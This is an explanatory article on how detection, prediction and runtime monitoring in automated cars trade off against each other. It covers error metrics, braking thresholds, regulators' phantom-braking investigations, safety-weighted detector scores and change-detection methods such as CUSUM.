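# Trade-offs among prediction, detection and monitoring performance in autonomous systems

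## The parts of an autonomous system and the measures used to judge them

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, interprets them and acts without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, some surgical robots and drones that fly over cities. Such a machine has to detect what is around it and predict what will happen next. Because it sometimes gets these wrong, software or a person also monitors it for signs of failure. Detection, prediction and monitoring each have their own performance measures, and improving one measure often worsens another. For example, a detector set to find every pedestrian also makes a car brake for more shadows, and a bigger network may give better answers but take longer to produce them.

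An automated car is a convenient case to follow, since it does all of these jobs several times a second.

### One scene at ten frames a second

Suppose a car is moving at 50 km/h down a street lined with parked vans when a woman steps out from between two of them. The car's perception software handles ten frames a second, the rate in a "realistic example" from *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023). The software therefore has a tenth of a second to process each frame, and the car travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

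*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence of stages. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Here it puts a box around the woman and labels it "pedestrian", with a confidence of, say, 0.8. Prediction forecasts her path over the next several seconds. Planning uses that forecast to pick a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

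According to Cheng and colleagues, perception can miss an object, report a "ghost" object that is not there, or give an object the wrong label or size. While the car is driving, no correct answer is available to compare the output with, so a runtime monitor has to rely on indirect signs. It can compare the camera with another sensor, apply basic physics, look for contradictions between successive frames, or check whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity on the training data. For example, a pedestrian who is present in one frame, absent in the next and back in the one after is a fair sign that something is wrong.

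An alarm is only useful if the car can act on it. The usual responses are to hand control to a human driver or to brake hard. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that a handover can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may not be safe on a highway. The monitor also adds delay. If it needs five frames to establish that the detector has lost the woman, the car travels another seven metres before it reacts.

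Many newer cars use end-to-end driving, in which engineers train one model to go from sensor data to a driving action or path instead of building separate stages. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole stack with a single neural network. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many end-to-end systems still represent objects, free space and lanes internally, and still train on detection and prediction as side tasks. Failures in end-to-end systems are harder to trace to one component than failures in systems with separate stages.

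### Familiar inputs, unfamiliar inputs and the operational design domain

The detector is much more likely to find the woman if she looks like the people in its training data. Inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Inputs can be OOD for different reasons. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a model whose training categories did not include dogs. Fog or a faulty sensor changes how a scene looks but not what is in it. A detector trained on summer pictures may struggle with winter coats. Someone may also deliberately alter the scene, for instance by painting black lines on the road that a network mistakes for lane markings.

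OOD detection is easily confused with OOD generalisation, or robustness. If the woman appears in fog, OOD detection means flagging the frame as unfamiliar, and OOD generalisation means finding her despite the fog.

Cheng and colleagues remark that machine learning has no unambiguous definition of the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Ferreira and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong outputs, since many unfamiliar frames do no harm and some ordinary ones produce errors. That seems the right test for what the car needs, but much of the published research still scores OOD detection.

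BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), following the vehicle-engineering standard SAE J3016, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". The glossary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. Safety guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state.

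Regulation now covers the operational design domain (ODD). A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the draft rules, manufacturers have to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the car will meet, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

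A system's operational design domain (ODD) and its training data may not cover the same conditions. For example, a car's ODD may include rain after dark even though its training data contain hardly any of it. Cheng and colleagues note that in practice the ODD is often defined only implicitly, by whatever the collected data happen to cover, which leaves no independent description to check the data against.

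### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose engineers cut a test recording into 1,000 image patches, 50 of which contain a pedestrian, and run the detector on each. Every answer falls into one of four cells (the counts are illustrative):

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector reports a pedestrian | 45 true positives | 15 false positives (false alarms) |
| Detector reports nothing | 5 false negatives (missed detections) | 935 true negatives |

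Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, here 45 / (45 + 5) = 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 45 / (45 + 15) = 75%. The false positive rate is the share of empty patches that it reports as pedestrians, here 15 / (15 + 935), or about 1.6%.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98%, but this means little here because a detector that never reported anything would score 95%. Precision has a subtler problem because it depends on how common pedestrians are. If the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, is used on a quieter road with 50 pedestrians in 10,000 patches, its precision falls to about 22%.

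The table also applies to monitors if "positive" means an output that should be rejected. Its cells then correspond roughly to safety gain (the share of cases a monitor rightly rejects), residual hazard (the share it wrongly lets through) and availability cost (the share it wrongly rejects).

All these counts belong to one threshold, the confidence above which the detector reports a pedestrian. To judge the scores without committing to a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area beneath it has a simple meaning, which the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) writes as

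AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a random positive case and S⁻ that of a random negative one. If three pedestrians score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two empty patches score 0.5 and 0.2, the pedestrian has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

A car has to run at one threshold, however, and a good average over all thresholds can hide a poor result at that one. Engineers therefore often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95). For the pedestrian detector, they lower the threshold until the detector finds 95% of pedestrians, then measure the share of empty patches that it wrongly reports as pedestrians.

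FPR95 values for OOD detection are comparable only if the studies define the metric the same way, including which class counts as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Other studies fix the detection of OOD inputs at 95% and report the share of in-distribution inputs the detector rejects. These are different points on the ROC curve, and a detector can perform well at one and only moderately at the other. Ferreira and colleagues list another variant, the share of invalid inputs caught when 95% of valid ones pass. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) uses the same operating point, with OOD inputs as the positive class, and calls the measure TPR5. If "invalid" means OOD, this share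 is 100% minus the FPR95 of the first convention.

Calibration, which the measures above do not test, is the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of 100 reports made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Calibration and AUROC are surprisingly independent. Halving every score in a well-calibrated system preserves the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same, but the confidences become much too low.

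Cheng and colleagues showed how far off a network's probabilities can be. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. It labelled around 4,000 of the pictures as digits with a probability between 0.95 and 1. When they divided the network's raw scores by three before converting them to probabilities, a cutoff at 0.6 filtered out much of the clothing while keeping performance on digits. Clothing is an easy test, and they give their own experiment, which used no other unfamiliar data, as an example of how not to collect data.

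### Scoring a forecast and a plan

A forecast path is rarely just right or wrong, so its measure is a distance. Average displacement error (ADE) is the gap between forecast and real position, averaged over the time steps, and final displacement error (FDE) is the gap at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖ and FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖,

with p̂ₜ the forecast position at step t, pₜ the real one and T the number of steps. If the forecast of the woman's position is off by 0.2 metres after one second, 0.6 after two and 1.6 after three, the ADE is 0.8 metres and the FDE 1.6.

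Researchers apply the same formulas to the car's own plan by measuring its distance from the path a human driver took in a recording. In this open-loop evaluation, the plan does not affect the recording, so the car is back on the human's path at each new frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the plan moves the car, in a simulator or on a road, and the next frame depends on where the car has gone.

Open-loop and closed-loop scores can disagree in either direction. If the human driver braked for a woman in the road and the software would have steered safely around her, the open-loop score counts the difference as error. A plan that brakes slightly late may differ very little from the recording in any single frame, and the lateness adds up only in closed loop. Closed-loop simulation is also imperfect, because simulated streets differ from real ones. Guan and colleagues recommend at least one test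 on real recordings and at least one in a simulator whose traffic reacts.

### Where the conflicts come from

With several measures in play, "better" needs a definition. Suppose three detectors are available:

| Detector | Recall | Time per frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 60 ms |
| B | 95% | 90 ms |
| C | 88% | 80 ms |

A is a better choice than C because it finds more pedestrians in less time. Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, because each is better on one measure. A and B form the Pareto front, the set of available designs that no other available design beats on one measure without doing worse on another.

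Conflicts between measures have at least four sources. The simplest is that one threshold affects both missed detections and false alarms. Lowering the threshold of the pedestrian detector in the count table might let it find 48 of the 50 pedestrians but also cause 72 false alarms, which would raise recall to 96% and reduce precision to 40%. The better setting depends on how serious each kind of error is.

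Functions also share time and computing power. If perception, prediction and planning use 95 of the 100 milliseconds available, five are left for the monitor. Some monitoring methods need far more because they run the network several times on each frame and compare the outputs. Ferreira and colleagues warn that these methods may not suit machines with real-time and power limits.

A third kind of conflict arises when a model is trained on two competing goals. Guan and colleagues describe a planner that is trained to match a recorded path over a long horizon and, as a result, may respond too slowly when another car suddenly cuts in. If training puts too much weight on avoiding immediate collisions, the planner may freeze or crawl. Training goals do not have to conflict, though. Guan and colleagues also regard side tasks such as detection and forecasting as one of the main reasons that modern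 end-to-end systems work.

Finally, a system can score well on a measure without doing what people want. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), on unfamiliar objects in object detection, points out that AUROC and FPR95 don't account for unknown objects that a detector misses entirely. An object without a box has no score to rank, so a detector could do well on both measures while missing an object in the road. Plain error counts have a related fault. They give the same weight to mistaking a tree for a street lamp as to missing a pedestrian, though only the second is likely to kill someone.

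Some trade-offs are unavoidable. If a van completely hides the woman, the image is the same whether or not she is there, so software that uses only that image cannot tell the difference. Any rule that brakes for more hidden pedestrians will also brake for more vans with nobody behind them. Other trade-offs result from current designs. A detector with 95% recall at 60 milliseconds would be a better choice than either A or B, and nothing in the table rules it out. Finding a trade-off across ten tested designs doesn't prove that every design must have it. That requires an argument about the problem itself, such as the one about the van.

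A design that eases one trade-off may also introduce another. Large language models can add useful knowledge to a driving system, but they are slow. A system named DiMA avoids the delay by using one to train a vision-based planner, so the car can then drive without the language model. Guan and colleagues caution that the transfer may lose some of the rarer reasoning. Lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, helps in the dark, where a camera-only system must accept either more missed pedestrians or more false alarms. But lidar adds to the cost of the car. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware in Waymo's sensor-rich cars costs an order of magnitude more than that in a comparably capable Tesla, which relies on cameras.

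## Missed detections against false alarms

A detector assigns a confidence score to each possible detection and passes only those above a threshold to the rest of the car. In the pedestrian example, the detector found three more pedestrians when the threshold was lowered, but it also raised 57 more false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each type of error is and how often hazards occur, neither of which can be determined from the detector's scores.

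### Moving along the curve and moving the curve

Lowering a pedestrian detector's threshold can only add detections. Some of these will be real pedestrians and others will be empty patches, so recall and the false positive rate rise together as the detector moves along its ROC curve.

A simple model shows what this exchange looks like. Suppose the raw scores of empty patches follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of pedestrians follow the same bell curve around 3. For a threshold t,

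false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t) and recall = 1 − Φ(t − 3),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The last column of the table gives a better detector, whose pedestrian scores centre on 4.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall, pedestrians centred on 3 | Recall, pedestrians centred on 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
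| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 99.9% |

As the threshold falls, each added point of recall brings more false positives. For the weaker detector, lowering the threshold from 2.5 to 2.0 raises recall by 15 points and false positives by less than 2 points. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 raises recall by about 4 points and false positives by 9 points.

Changing the threshold can't make the weaker detector match the better one. Rescaling its scores can't either, because their ranking stays the same. Engineers have to further separate the scores for real objects from the scores for background, with better training, a better network or more information. Lidar adds information at night. A second frame also adds information, but waiting for it takes time.

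Better training also has a limit. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that the best possible rule ranks each image by how much more probable it is with a pedestrian present than without one. No other rule that uses the same image has higher recall at the same false positive rate. A detector that already ranked images this way could improve only with more information. Real networks fall short of this limit, usually by an unknown amount.

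### What each error costs

Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real hazard, and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. If the car brakes, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it doesn't, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, which rearranges to p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

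If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The car should then brake even when it estimates a 99.8% chance that the road is clear.

That derivation assumes that braking always prevents the harm. If it works only half the time, the expected benefit of braking halves, and the threshold rises to 1/501, or about 0.2%. The relative harm of a miss and a false alarm also changes from moment to moment. Hard braking carries little risk on an empty street and much more with a lorry close behind. If a miss is only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2%. A gentler response, such as easing off the accelerator, does less harm when it is unnecessary, so it should have a lower threshold than hard braking.

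A harder problem is that the rule needs a well-calibrated probability, and checking calibration at values near 0.001 takes many thousands of labelled examples. Some networks label images of clothing as digits with 95% confidence, which is reason to doubt that their probabilities are accurate at that level of precision.

Engineers can avoid relying on calibration by choosing the threshold from recorded errors. They count the misses and false alarms at each candidate threshold, multiply each count by a weight for how serious that error is, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. In the pedestrian example, the lower threshold causes 19 extra false alarms for each extra pedestrian found, so it is the better choice if a miss is weighted more than 19 times as heavily as a false alarm. On the quieter road, with 50 pedestrians in 10,000 patches, the same change causes about 199 extra false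 alarms for each extra pedestrian found. The best threshold can therefore differ between the two roads even when the detector and the weights are the same.

### Rare hazards and many frames

Most of the frames that a car processes contain nothing to brake for. Suppose a hazard is present in one frame out of 10,000, and the detector has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million frames there are 100 hazard frames, of which the detector finds 99. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 frames. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

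99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

In general, with a hazard in a share π of frames,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Improving recall from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

Under the cost rule, the car should still brake when this detector raises an alarm, because the 1% chance of a real hazard is ten times the 0.1% threshold. If a false alarm counts as one unit and a miss as 1,000, ignoring the detector would add up to 100,000 units over the million frames, while braking at every alarm would add up to about 11,000.

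This conclusion is hard to accept because of the frame rate. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so even a false positive rate of 0.001 per frame, ten times better than in the example, means 36 false alarms an hour. If each one triggered hard braking, the car would brake hard every 100 seconds on average, which passengers would not accept. The rate would have to fall to one in a million frames to give one false alarm in roughly 28 hours of driving.

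There may be fewer braking events than false alarms because errors tend to cluster. A shadow that triggers false alarms in ten consecutive frames causes one unneeded braking event instead of ten. Designers can also require detections in several frames before the car brakes, but this delays its reaction. Clustering also limits how much this requirement helps, since the same error may occur in consecutive frames.

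The calculation also shows a weakness in using a fixed ratio to weigh the harm of missed detections against that of false alarms. The 36th unneeded stop in an hour probably does more harm than the first, because so many stops may lead the driver to switch the system off, after which it detects nothing.

### Unneeded braking as a hazard

A low detection threshold reduces missed detections but produces more false alarms, which can be dangerous as well as annoying. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) listed whether a false positive is safety-critical among the questions that the industry had not settled. The answer depends largely on how hard the car brakes and whether another vehicle is following.

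Suppose the driver behind brakes exactly as the car in front did, but 1.5 seconds later. The gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. If the front car slows by 24 km/h, the gap shrinks by 10 metres. If it stops from 100 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 42 metres, which is more than the 28 metres available to a driver following one second behind at that speed.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has investigated both mild and severe cases of unexpected braking. In June 2026 it closed an inquiry into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead. Many described sunny conditions and shadows on the road. The braking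 came from adaptive cruise control and the driving features built on it, not the separate emergency braking system.

NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, including the 1,182 complaints listed in its *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026). It found no collisions. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard" but said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

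NHTSA noted that the timing of some of the Tesla reports matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Removing a sensor removes information, so one would expect a worse ROC curve, although matching dates don't prove the cause. Tesla issued software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and by 2025 reported incidents had fallen to 19 for the year. NHTSA's summary has no matching count of real hazards missed, so the updates may have improved the detector or just raised its threshold for braking.

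NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) examines allegations that emergency braking in Honda Insight and Passport vehicles activated with nothing in the way. It covers about 295,000 vehicles. The agency reviewed 475 possibly related reports, three of which alleged a crash. Honda replied that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. Many of the complaints, however, described dealers who could not reproduce the braking or called it normal.

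According to Insurance Journal's *US Upgrades Probe Into Emergency Braking Issues in Certain Honda Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA upgraded the Honda case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can demand a recall. A December 2025 copy of the case record, *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025), lists the investigation as pending, with no recall.

Tesla had over 20 times as many reports per vehicle as Honda, but only the Honda reports included alleged crashes. This fits the shrinking-gap calculation, in which one severe stop can matter more than many mild ones. However, it is weak evidence because the counts are not adjusted for distance driven and the two manufacturers may record complaints differently. NHTSA also observed that Tesla complaints rose around recalls and news coverage.

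NHTSA has been investigating certain heavy Freightliner trucks since 2023 after 18 complaints of emergency braking with no obstacle, as the trucking magazine Land Line reported in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026). Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. Truckers commenting on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles described false activations caused by the shadows of overpasses and by guardrails on curves.

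Missed detections remain a serious problem in the same technology. A US standard adopted in 2024 requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking that works at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and also brakes for pedestrians. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false-positive braking and its risks.

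Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" that further endangers road users. A delay does leave more cars on the road that miss pedestrians in the dark. But a manufacturer that had to meet the stricter tests with its present sensors might do so by lowering detection thresholds, which would cause more false braking and shift some of the risk to the people driving behind.

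It is therefore not safe to favor either error. Suppressing false alarms can be deadly too. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 delayed hard braking for a second to guard against false alarms. A safety target has to cover both errors, with a share allotted to each.

### Scoring objects by how much they matter

So far every missed object has counted the same. Aravantinos and Schlicht argued that safety engineers need finer categories of error, such as a missed pedestrian, a missed bicycle or a car mistaken for a pedestrian. They also warned that measuring a network's performance for safety takes far more than an F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number.

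Position and movement matter as well as type. A car heading straight for the vehicle is much more important to detect than one driving away from it, but ordinary recall treats them alike. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, proposed giving each object a weight between 0 and 1, built from three quantities:

- d, its present distance from the vehicle;
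- r, how close it will come if both keep their current velocity;
- t, the time until it reaches that closest point.

Each quantity has a limit, D, R or T, beyond which it contributes nothing. The partial weights are

a = 1 − (d/D)², b = 1 − (r/R)², c = 1 − (t/T)²,

with negative values set to zero, and the combined weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a car 24 metres away that will pass within 4 metres in 4 seconds has partial weights of 0.36, 0.96 and 0.75, so κ is 0.99. If a car at the same distance is driving away, only its distance counts, and κ is 0.36. Because of the way the formula multiplies the terms, one high partial weight is enough to make an object critical. Some later papers, including *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), wrongly call κ a linear combination of the three weights.

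Ceccarelli and Montecchi then replace the counts in recall and precision with sums of weights. Let κ be the weight computed from an object's real position and velocity, and κ′ the weight computed from the detector's estimates:

weighted recall = (sum of κ′ over objects found) / (sum of κ over all real objects)

weighted precision = (sum of κ over objects found) / (sum of κ′ over all objects reported)

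Weighted recall and weighted precision are both capped at 1. Suppose three cars have weights of 0.99, 0.36 and 0.05, and the detector estimates their positions and velocities correctly. Missing any one of them gives an ordinary recall of 67%. Weighted recall is 96% if the detector misses the least important car and 29% if it misses the most important. One weakness is that a detector can raise its weighted recall by exaggerating the danger of the objects it finds, but this lowers its weighted precision.

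Their experiment used nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and considered only cars within 50 metres. They ran nine existing detectors, two using cameras and seven using lidar, on 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. Average precision (AP), the usual measure for ranking such detectors, averages precision over the thresholds, weighting each threshold by the recall it adds. They computed the same average from the weighted measures and called it critical average precision. They repeated this for 1,500 combinations of the limits D, R and T.

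The ranking often changed. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the real car to count, the new ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 of the 1,500 combinations. With a tolerance of 4 metres, it differed in 1,425. The preprint, *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), has these scores for a tolerance of 2 metres and limits of 10 metres, 35 metres and 8 seconds:

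| Detector | Sensor | AP | Critical AP | Rank by AP | Rank by critical AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REG1.6 | Lidar | 0.874 | 0.8837 | 1 | 4 |
| SSNREG | Lidar | 0.872 | 0.8912 | 2 | 1 |
| REG400 | Lidar | 0.870 | 0.8839 | 3 | 2 |
| REGSEC | Lidar | 0.863 | 0.8838 | 4 | 3 |
| SSN | Lidar | 0.860 | 0.8691 | 5 | 6 |
| FPN | Lidar | 0.857 | 0.8748 | 6 | 5 |
| SEC | Lidar | 0.833 | 0.8611 | 7 | 7 |
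| PGD | Camera | 0.703 | 0.7382 | 8 | 8 |
| FCOS | Camera | 0.655 | 0.7061 | 9 | 9 |

The detector with the highest AP falls to fourth place, but the differences are small. Only 0.0002 separates second place from fourth, and the authors chose these limits because they produced some of the largest changes in rank. The experiment shows that AP is a poor way to choose between detectors of nearly equal quality, but the broad ordering holds, including the large gap between lidar and cameras.

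The weights have a larger effect on the apparent trade-off between the two errors. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found that SSNREG's ordinary precision fell sharply as its ordinary recall rose above 85%. When they used the weighted measures with a 1-metre tolerance, some combinations of limits gave a weighted precision above 0.8 even with a weighted recall of at least 0.9. The detector was the same, but many of the errors that lowered its ordinary precision involved cars that were far away or heading elsewhere, and the weighted measures count those errors less.

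This makes the choice of limits important. The limits with the best scores were 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, but the authors caution that these may be impractical because they cover so little space and time. A car at 100 km/h covers 25 metres in under a second. Engineers should set the limits based on the speeds and roads in the operational design domain before they compare detectors, since otherwise they can pick limits that favour the detector they prefer.

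*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) tested the weighted measures by introducing errors near the vehicle. Adding nonexistent cars reduced weighted precision and left weighted recall unchanged. Removing real cars reduced weighted recall and, to a lesser extent, weighted precision. So the measures respond to the errors they are supposed to capture.

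SSNREG's weighted scores agreed only partly with another safety measure, which compares the path a planner chooses from the detector's output with the path it chooses from the true positions. Across 894 scenes without planted errors, the rank correlation between the two was 0.32, where 1 would be full agreement. In one scene, removing the nearest car cut SSNREG's weighted recall from 0.998 to 0.720, yet the planned path moved slightly closer to the correct one. Either measure could be misleading here, because SSNREG's weights assume that every road user keeps a constant velocity and the other score depends on how good the planner is. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both.

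Training can also take criticality into account. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a training penalty that grows as a pedestrian gets closer and the worst-case time to collision gets shorter. Two detectors trained this way on nuScenes missed fewer critical pedestrians without performing worse on the others. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to the position of the box around an object, giving more weight to the parts that matter most to the vehicle's safety.

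A heavier penalty for missing nearby people can lead a network to give higher scores to anything nearby, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold there. The network may then miss fewer critical pedestrians even if its ROC curve hasn't moved. To check whether the curve has moved, engineers have to compare recall for critical pedestrians at the same rate of false alarms close to the car.

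## Accuracy against reaction time

A detector that combines several frames can raise fewer false alarms without missing more pedestrians, but the car keeps moving while the frames come in. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and ten frames a second, it travels 2 metres between frames. A larger network can also improve accuracy, but it takes longer to run. Earlier warnings leave more time to react, but they rely on forecasts further into the future, which are usually less accurate.

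### Waiting for confirmation

The simplest way to combine frames is a confirmation rule. For example, the car might brake only after the detector has reported a pedestrian in three frames in a row. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm in one empty frame in 1,000, and that errors in different frames are independent. The chance of three false alarms in a window of three frames is then

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion.

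At 36,000 frames an hour, waiting for two more frames before braking would reduce false braking from 36 times an hour to about once in 28,000 hours. The wait adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 metres.

The wait is longer if the detector misses the pedestrian in one of the three frames, because the count then restarts. If the detector finds her with probability p in each frame, the average number of frames until three detections in a row is

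(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) × p³).

The average is 3.7 frames when p is 0.9 and 9.1 frames when p is 0.6, compared with 1.1 and 1.7 frames without the rule. For a pedestrian who is hard to see, the rule therefore adds an average of 0.74 seconds, or about 15 metres of travel, compared with the minimum of 4 metres.

A looser rule requires detections in any three of the last five frames. When p is 0.6, the detector has a 68% chance of satisfying it within five frames, compared with 39% for three in a row. Independent false alarms still satisfy it very rarely, in about one window in 100 million.

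In practice, however, false alarms tend to cluster, as those caused by shadows do. Suppose the detector still raises false alarms in one frame in 1,000, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The chance of three in a row is then 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 1,200. The detector produces 3.6 runs of false alarms an hour, which last ten frames on average, and 81% of them last at least three frames. The confirmation rule therefore reduces false braking only from 3.6 times an hour to 2.9. Requiring ten frames in a row would reduce it to 1.4 times an hour but add 0.9 seconds of delay, or 18 metres of travel.

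A second sensor that fails for different reasons would help more than extra camera frames. For instance, a shadow on the road is much less likely to cause an error in lidar than in a camera.

A confirmation rule can also fail when the warning is intermittent. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes such a case in a driving simulator, involving a monitor tested for comparison with the paper's own system. The monitor measured how evenly a driving model scored its 32 best candidate paths, treating even scores as a sign of uncertainty, and slowed the car after three high-risk updates in a row. When the car approached a pedestrian in its lane, the warning did not last for three updates, and the car hit the pedestrian.

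AutoAgent0 avoided this collision, as did two other methods that checked the positions of detected objects. A faster trigger might not have saved the pedestrian, because the driving model's scores may have been a poor sign of danger. It might also have done harm elsewhere. Even with the confirmation rule, adding the monitor cut the share of routes the car completed successfully from 63.8% to 46.3%, in one run on each of 160 routes.

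One of the successful methods, a safe-distance rule, requested braking as soon as the distance became unsafe and released the brake only after three safe updates in a row. Confirming only the release adds no delay to the car's reaction, but it makes each unneeded stop longer. The rule also reduced the share of successful routes to 55.6%.

### Quickest change detection

Confirmation rules discard information because they treat a score just below the threshold the same as a very low one. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) algorithm, which E. S. Page published in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), adds up the evidence instead. It is the central method of quickest change detection, the theory of how soon one can detect a change in a data stream while keeping false alarms rare.

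Let f₀ be the distribution of the detector's scores on an empty road and f₁ the distribution when a pedestrian is present. CUSUM keeps a running total W, which starts at zero. For each new score x, it does the following:

1. Calculate ℓ = log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)), using the natural logarithm. This is positive if the score is more typical of a pedestrian and negative if it is more typical of an empty road.
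2. Add ℓ to W. If the result is below zero, set W to zero.
3. Raise an alarm if W has reached a threshold h. Otherwise, wait for the next frame.

Without the reset to zero, an hour of empty road would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a pedestrian would have to cancel all of it before the alarm went off.

Take a distant pedestrian whose scores follow a bell curve around 1, while the scores for an empty road follow a bell curve around 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. In this case ℓ is simply x − 0.5. Five frames might go like this:

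| Frame | Score x | ℓ | Running total W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

With h set to 3, CUSUM raises the alarm at frame 5. A rule that required three consecutive scores above 1 would have restarted its count at frame 4, even though that frame was mild evidence for a pedestrian.

A threshold of 3 is too low for a real car. Gary Lorden worked out how much delay a stricter limit on false alarms requires in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). He required an average of at least γ frames before a false alarm. He then took the worst case for the delay, over every moment at which the change could happen and every sequence of scores that could come before it. For large γ, the shortest worst-case delay that any method can achieve is approximately

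delay = log γ / I frames,

where I is the information per frame, meaning the average value of ℓ when a pedestrian is present. CUSUM with h = log γ keeps to the limit on false alarms and approaches this delay as γ grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved a stronger result: with its threshold set to match γ exactly, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for any γ.

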